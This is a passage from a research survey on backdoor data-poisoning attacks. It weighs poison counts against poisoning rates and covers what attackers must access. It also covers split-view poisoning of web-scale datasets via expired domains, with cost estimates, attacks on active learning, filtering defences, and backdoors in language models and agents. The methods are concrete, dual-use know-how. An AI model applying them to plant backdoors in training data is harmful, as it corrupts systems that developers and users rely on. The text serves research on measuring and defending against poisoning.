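Theory supports a small count only under certain conditions. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can be enough if it is strong enough. For a linear classifier, the attacker picks a random direction and places the poisoned example at a distance r from the origin, where

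r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here n is the number of training examples, R is the largest distance of any clean example from the origin, τ limits how closely the clean examples line up with the attacker's direction, and C sets how heavily training penalises errors. For large n, the bound is close to nτR, so with ten times as much clean data, a poisoned example must be about ten times as strong to meet it. Meeting the bound is sufficient for the attack to work, but much weaker examples also worked in the paper's experiments. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so an attacker who poisons images can't keep raising the strength as the dataset grows.

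Some earlier theoretical results measure the attacker's budget as a share of the dataset, and others measure it as a number of examples. According to Peinemann and colleagues, some guarantees become useless as the poisoned share shrinks, while another guarantee requires a number of poisoned examples that depends on the number of input features and the permitted error, but not on the size of the dataset.

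Comparing ordinary datasets also doesn't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned images is the better measure. In Yang and colleagues' tests with random selection and the BadNets trigger, the attack needed 7.5 times as many poisoned images on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10 to achieve similar success. CIFAR-10 has half as many training images, so neither the number nor the percentage stayed constant. The datasets also differ in image size and number of classes.

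For supervised image classifiers, the evidence is against the general rule that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training set, but it doesn't establish that the number of poisoned images needed is constant. A count is probably the better first guess for a backdoor with a clear trigger, and it should be reported with the range of dataset sizes on which it has been tested.

### What both numbers leave out

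Neither the number nor the percentage of poisoned images reflects how strong the trigger is. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* tested the hidden-trigger backdoor with 800 poisoned images and patches of different sizes. The attack succeeded 20% of the time with a patch 3 pixels wide, 33% with 5 pixels and 69% with 8. Faint triggers often need more poisoned images. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) poisons 0.3% of CIFAR-10 in its low-rate tests but raises this to 2% for WaNet and BppAttack, because networks have trouble learning these attacks' nearly invisible triggers at low rates.

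The number of classes matters most for clean-label attacks, which can poison only images from the target class. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* lowers the rate for these attacks from 5% of the training set to 0.7% on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet, but the lower rates require the attacker to control a larger share of the target class. 5% of CIFAR-10 is half of one class, while 0.7% of CIFAR-100 is 70% of a class and 0.4% of Tiny ImageNet is 80%.

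The victim's training method can matter more than the budget. With 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the clean-label backdoor in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* succeeded in 86% of trials. When the victim normalised the images and randomly flipped and cropped them, as is common practice, the success rate fell to 1%.

Training length and batch size affect how often the network learns from the poison. Twenty poisoned images give 400 exposures over 20 epochs and 2,000 over 100. Souly and colleagues found that when each batch contained more poisoned samples, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model has to train on poison in a certain number of separate steps. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found that smaller batches consistently gave higher attack success in models that describe program code, at poisoning rates from 0.01% to 10%. In a small batch, fewer clean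 samples dilute a poisoned sample's effect on the training step.

An attack's success also depends on which images are poisoned, as the comparisons of selection methods showed. *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (2024) likewise found that poisoning images with a high value for ordinary training worked better than poisoning the same number of low-value images, especially at low poisoning rates.

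### What a paper should report

Papers should report at least the number of poisoned images, the size of the training set and the size of the target class, so that readers can work out any percentage. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on clean-label attacks, gives the poisoning rate both as a share of the whole training set and as a share of the target class. Papers should also state whether the poisoned images replaced clean ones or were added to them.

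A useful description of the attack also includes the trigger's size and strength in training and at test time, the pool of images eligible for poisoning, the selection rule and, ideally, the list of poisoned images. It should also give the victim's network, number of epochs, batch size and any random changes to the images.

Testing an attack at one budget is rarely enough. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested simple classifiers on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and every backdoor attack succeeded at least 96.7% of the time at every poisoning rate, including 5% and 20%, so the results can't show how many images an attacker needs. A study is more informative if it lowers the number of poisoned images until the attack fails and reports the success rate at each count, or at least the smallest count that reaches a stated success rate.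 *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) does something similar by setting each attack's poisoning rate to the minimum that gives about 90% success.

A paper that makes a claim about larger datasets needs to vary the count and the dataset size separately. Four combinations would already be useful:

| Poison count | 10,000 training images | 50,000 training images |
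|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 5% | 1% |

Attack success should be the same across each row if only the number of poisoned images matters, and the same in the two 1% cells if only the percentage matters. Both training sets should have the same classes in the same proportions, and the attacker should use the same trigger and selection rule throughout. The test should be run once with equal epochs and once with equal training steps. With equal epochs, the larger dataset gets five times as many steps, but with equal steps, each of its poisoned images appears only a fifth as often.

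## What must the attacker control and know?

"The attacker poisons 1% of the training set" describes the size of an attack but not what the attacker needs to carry it out. The attacker needs write access to alter or add images and, for some attacks, to set labels. They may also need read access to the rest of the data, knowledge of the victim's network and training settings, and computing time.

Papers on selection usually assume the attacker has a lot of access to the training data. In the paper by He and colleagues, the attacker can read the whole clean training set and alter part of it, which they describe as the common assumption. Nguyen and colleagues object that this is often unrealistic, because someone who supplies part of a dataset may know nothing about the rest.

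| Method | Write access | Read access | Knowledge of the victim's training | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection from the whole training set | Any image, plus its label in a dirty-label attack | At most the labels, to include or exclude the target class | None | Under a second |
| Surrogate-based scoring | Any image that might score well, plus its label in a dirty-label attack | All images and labels | None required, but a surrogate that resembles the victim's network helps | From 15 epochs of training (learned selection) to 600 (FUS) |
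| Pretrained-feature scoring (coverage) | Any image outside the target class, plus its label | The candidate images and their labels | None | 21 seconds on CIFAR-10, with a downloaded network |
| Single-class supply | Images in the target class only | The target class only | None | One pass through a downloaded network |

Random selection asks for less than surrogate-based scoring in every column except write access, where it asks for just as much.

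Depending on the trigger, an attacker who picks images at random may still need to know the victim's network. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, the hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded in 69% of trials when the attacker prepared the images with the same type of network as the victim's, but in 2% when the victim used a ResNet-18 instead.

### What a uniform draw requires

Suppose 50 people each supply 1,000 of the 50,000 images in a training set, and one of them is malicious. That person controls 2% of the data, so they can poison 1% of it by altering half of their own images. But they can't poison a uniform random 1% of the whole set, because only about 10 of those 500 images would be theirs.

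To poison a random 1% of the images in a dataset, drawn uniformly, an attacker must be able to alter any of them. Someone who has broken into the server that stores the data can do this, and so can a dishonest curator. Their main reason to stop at 1% is to avoid detection.

The contributor can still draw at random from their own 1,000 images. If those images are a random sample of the whole dataset, the draw is statistically the same as a uniform draw from all 50,000, and published results for random selection apply. Those results may not apply if the contributor's images all show one class or come from one camera.

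A contributor also may not know the poisoning rate. They know how many images they altered, but they can't calculate the rate without knowing the size of the final training set.

### How many images can one website supply?

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* includes a small case study of a victim who collects images from the web. The researchers searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source for each class supplied 5 (for "frog") to 14 (for "dog") images, averaging 8.3. The five largest sources together supplied 20 to 36.

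Clean-label studies on CIFAR-10 often poison 10% of the target class. In nine of the ten searches, no single source supplied that many images. The benchmark in the same paper still lets the attacker poison 10% of a class, which the researchers call a large budget in realistic settings.

In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, 10% of one class is only 0.01% of the data, or about 130 images in ImageNet-1K. A clean-label attacker who controlled one typical source could not reach the 1% or 5% poisoning rates common in defence papers.

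The case study covers only the first 100 results for ten common words, and a determined attacker could post images on several sites. If the victim used the search term as the label, a dirty-label attacker would also have to get, for example, a photograph of a truck into the results for "bird".

### Buying part of a web-scale dataset

An attacker may be able to buy control of some of the images in the largest collections. The publishers of LAION-400M, a collection of about 408 million images with captions, distribute a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads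 the images see different images at the same address.

They estimated that $60 a year would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The table gives their lower bounds on the share of several datasets that an attacker could control for $1,000. The last column multiplies that share by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable for $1,000 |
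|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | about 600 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | about 230,000 |

For the same money, an attacker can buy a much larger share of FaceScrub than of LAION-2B-en, but far fewer images. FaceScrub is therefore the easier target if a backdoor needs a certain percentage of the data, but an attacker who needs a few hundred images can buy that many from any of the six datasets.

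Poisoning a higher percentage of a dataset gets expensive because the attacker buys the domains with the most images per dollar first, so each further image costs more. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* cites an estimate that going from 0.01% to 0.1% of a dataset raises the cost from $10 to $10,000, and adds that 5% to 10% of a web-scale dataset would be extremely costly. The price also depends on the dataset. For example, Carlini and colleagues could have bought 0.1% of COYO-700M for $1,000. Only 0.71% of LAION-400M was on expired domains, so even buying all of them would not have been enough to poison 1% of it.

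An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, but may not need to. If a caption describes a bird, the attacker can use that image's address to host a photograph of a truck with the trigger added, which creates a dirty-label sample. The captions determine which entries are useful, but the attacker can use any truck photograph. They could therefore apply a selection method to their own collection of photographs, even if they can't alter any truck already in the dataset.

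Carlini and colleagues tested whether control of the images alone was enough. They found suitable captions in LAION-400M whose images were hosted on domains that cost $1,000 in total. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy (0.00025% of the dataset) and trained a CLIP model on it. The model classified one particular image as the attacker's chosen class in 60% of cases. This shows that poisoning only the images can work, but the attack used no trigger, so the result doesn't measure the success of a backdoor.

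The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets and returned an error message instead of images. Over six months, they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack. In CC-3M, one domain had changed both its owner and its images, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. They also found nothing malicious in a sample of domains from LAION-400M.

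A dataset's publisher can block the attack by including a cryptographic hash for each image. The hash is a short code that changes if the image file changes at all, so checking it also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably since its release, so a strict check would have discarded around 45% of the dataset.

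### Attackers with access to part of the data

He et al. also tested boundary sampling on pools smaller than the 10% of CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier. In each case, the attacker poisons a tenth of the images they can alter. The table gives attack success (%) for the BadNets trigger with no defence and with the Spectral Signatures defence.

| Images the attacker can alter | Poison count | No defence: random | No defence: boundary | Spectral Signatures: random | Spectral Signatures: boundary |
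|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 500 | 99.9 | 93.7 | 1.2 | 15.7 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 250 | 98.4 | 92.9 | 0.9 | 12.4 |
| 500 (1%) | 50 | 97.2 | 92.3 | 0.6 | 8.5 |

Under the same defence, boundary sampling with 50 poisoned images reached 18.7% when the images were chosen from the whole training set, but 8.5% when they were chosen from a set of 500. The poison count and the poisoning rate are the same in both cases, so neither reflects the difference.

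A typical set of 500 images contains only about one with a gap of 0.2 or less, so the attacker has to fill the other 49 places with images farther from the boundary. Random selection doesn't need images near the boundary. Without a defence, it lost less than 3 percentage points from the largest pool to the smallest, even though the poison count fell by 90%.

This experiment seems to limit only write access, since He and colleagues let the attacker read the whole clean training set to train the surrogate. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, limit read access too. Their victim combines a private dataset with images from several public sources, and the attacker can see and alter only some of the public images. They consider three restrictions:

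- A number-constrained attacker has few images to poison.
- A class-constrained attacker has images from only some of the classes, or from just one.
- A domain-constrained attacker has images that look different from the rest of the training data, such as images from another kind of source.

Attack success fell as each restriction tightened, especially for the blended trigger. In the tests of class restrictions, the attacker always poisoned 1,000 images (2% of the training set), so the drop in success came from which images the attacker had.

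Li and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, meaning that the network uses the ordinary content of a poisoned image as well as the trigger. If every poisoned sample is a truck labelled "bird", the network may learn that a truck with the trigger is a bird. A frog with the trigger matches only part of that pattern. A random draw from the whole dataset avoids the problem because the trigger appears on many kinds of image. This is another advantage a uniform draw gives the attacker that the poisoning rate does not measure.

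One of their remedies makes each image harder to recognise before adding the trigger. They can't use a surrogate trained on the victim's data, so they use CLIP, which can classify images from the class names alone. For each image x, they look for a small change δ that minimises

‖f_CLIP(x + δ) − (1/C, …, 1/C)‖²

where C is the number of classes and f_CLIP(x + δ) is the list of scores that CLIP gives to the C class names. No pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The ideal result is an image that CLIP rates as equally likely to belong to every class, which is the highest possible entropy. An attacker with too few images to find uncertain ones can thus make them. They still need to know the names of the victim's classes.

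### The supplier of a single class

The attacker in the clean-label study by Nguyen and colleagues can read even less of the data, only the class they supply. This could happen when a victim collects photographs of plant species from different countries, or when privacy rules keep each person's photographs separate in a face-recognition system. Someone who breaks into one supplier's storage would have the same access.

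An attacker who has images from only the class they supply must use that class as the target. They can't use FUS or the clean-label scores of Gao and colleagues, which require images from the other classes, but they can still pick atypical images with a pretrained network.

Within that class, though, the supplier can alter a far larger share of the images than any website in the Google Images study could. Someone who provides the whole class can easily poison 10% of it, but the largest source could not have done so in nine of the ten searches. A reported poisoning rate of "10% of the target class" could therefore be easy or impossible to achieve, depending on who the attacker is.

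### Nominal and effective poisoning rates

Victims often filter their data before training, so the poisoned share that an attacker submits can differ from the share the model trains on. The first is the nominal rate and the second the effective rate. If r is the nominal rate, s_p the fraction of poisoned samples that survive the filtering and s_c the fraction of clean samples that survive, then

effective rate = r·s_p / (r·s_p + (1 − r)·s_c)

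The two rates are equal only if poisoned and clean samples survive equally often.

In active learning, the victim has a large pool of unlabelled images and pays people to label only the most useful ones, often those the current model is most uncertain about. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked this step in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*. They gave a model trained on CIFAR-10 a pool of new, distorted images and poisoned 0.5% of the pool without changing any labels. The victim labelled 10% of the pool over ten rounds.

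The attacker starts with images of the target class for which the victim's model gives uncertain predictions. They try many small changes in noise, blur and brightness, add the trigger, and keep the version with the highest entropy. The table gives the results for the wavy SIG trigger, with effective rates calculated from the reported survival of the poisoned images.

| How the victim picks images to label | Poisoned images picked (%) | Effective rate among labelled images | Attack success (%) |
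|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.6 | 0.4% | 16.4 |
| Smallest margin between the top two classes | 35.5 | 1.8% | 30.0 |
| Highest entropy | 89.4 | 4.5% | 43.7 |
| Lowest top-class confidence | 95.8 | 4.8% | 48.2 |

All four rows have a nominal rate of 0.5%. When the victim picked images by entropy, the effective rate was about nine times higher. Even without the repeated changes, selection by entropy included 29.1% of the poisoned images, about three times as many as random selection would.

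This gain depends on knowing the victim's model. Zhi and colleagues assume the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. When they optimised the images on a different model, the victim picked poisoned images about as often as it would have by choosing at random, because different models are uncertain about different images. The attacker also has to look through the unlabelled images to find ones from the target class.

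Filtering can also work against the attacker. Zhao and Wressnegger's coreset defence discards images that the network quickly learns to classify with high confidence. On CIFAR-10, it cut a nominal poisoning rate of 5% to an effective rate of 0.54% or less.

Even routine checks can remove most poisoned records. In *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) study molecule classifiers trained on records that each contain a text description and a graph of atoms and bonds. Their check rejects records that are chemically invalid or whose text and graph don't match. On average, it admitted 5% to 26% of the poisoned records from four earlier attacks, depending on the attack and dataset, though the share varied widely between runs. If the check admits a tenth of the poisoned records and all of the clean ones, a nominal poisoning rate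 of 10% becomes an effective rate of about 1.1%.

On one dataset, the check reduced an attack's success from 83% to 13%. Some of this drop occurs because the researchers count a triggered molecule as a failed attack if the check rejects it at test time. They also designed an attack whose poisoned records always pass the check, and its success on that dataset was 99%. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues define "effective poisoning rate" as the fraction of poisoned records that survive (s_p), so their figure of 100% for this attack doesn't mean that the whole training set was poisoned.

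### When the attacker builds the model

Low poisoning rates make sense for an outsider who has limited write access and wants to avoid notice. An attacker who trains the model and then gives it to the victim, like the one in *BadNets*, isn't limited to low rates. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. Earlier work mostly used rates of 5% or less, but a malicious model builder can poison most or all of the fine-tuning data. Das and colleagues therefore argue for testing defences at high rates too.

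This attacker has full read and write access and full knowledge of the training, so choosing images carefully to save a few hundred poisoned samples gains them very little. Their main limit is that the finished model has to look normal to the victim. Across 161 training runs in *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in language-model agents, no backdoor trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples worked at least 90% of the time, even when the poison made up 49% of the data. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor stopped being hidden, because the clean examples teach the model to behave normally without the trigger.
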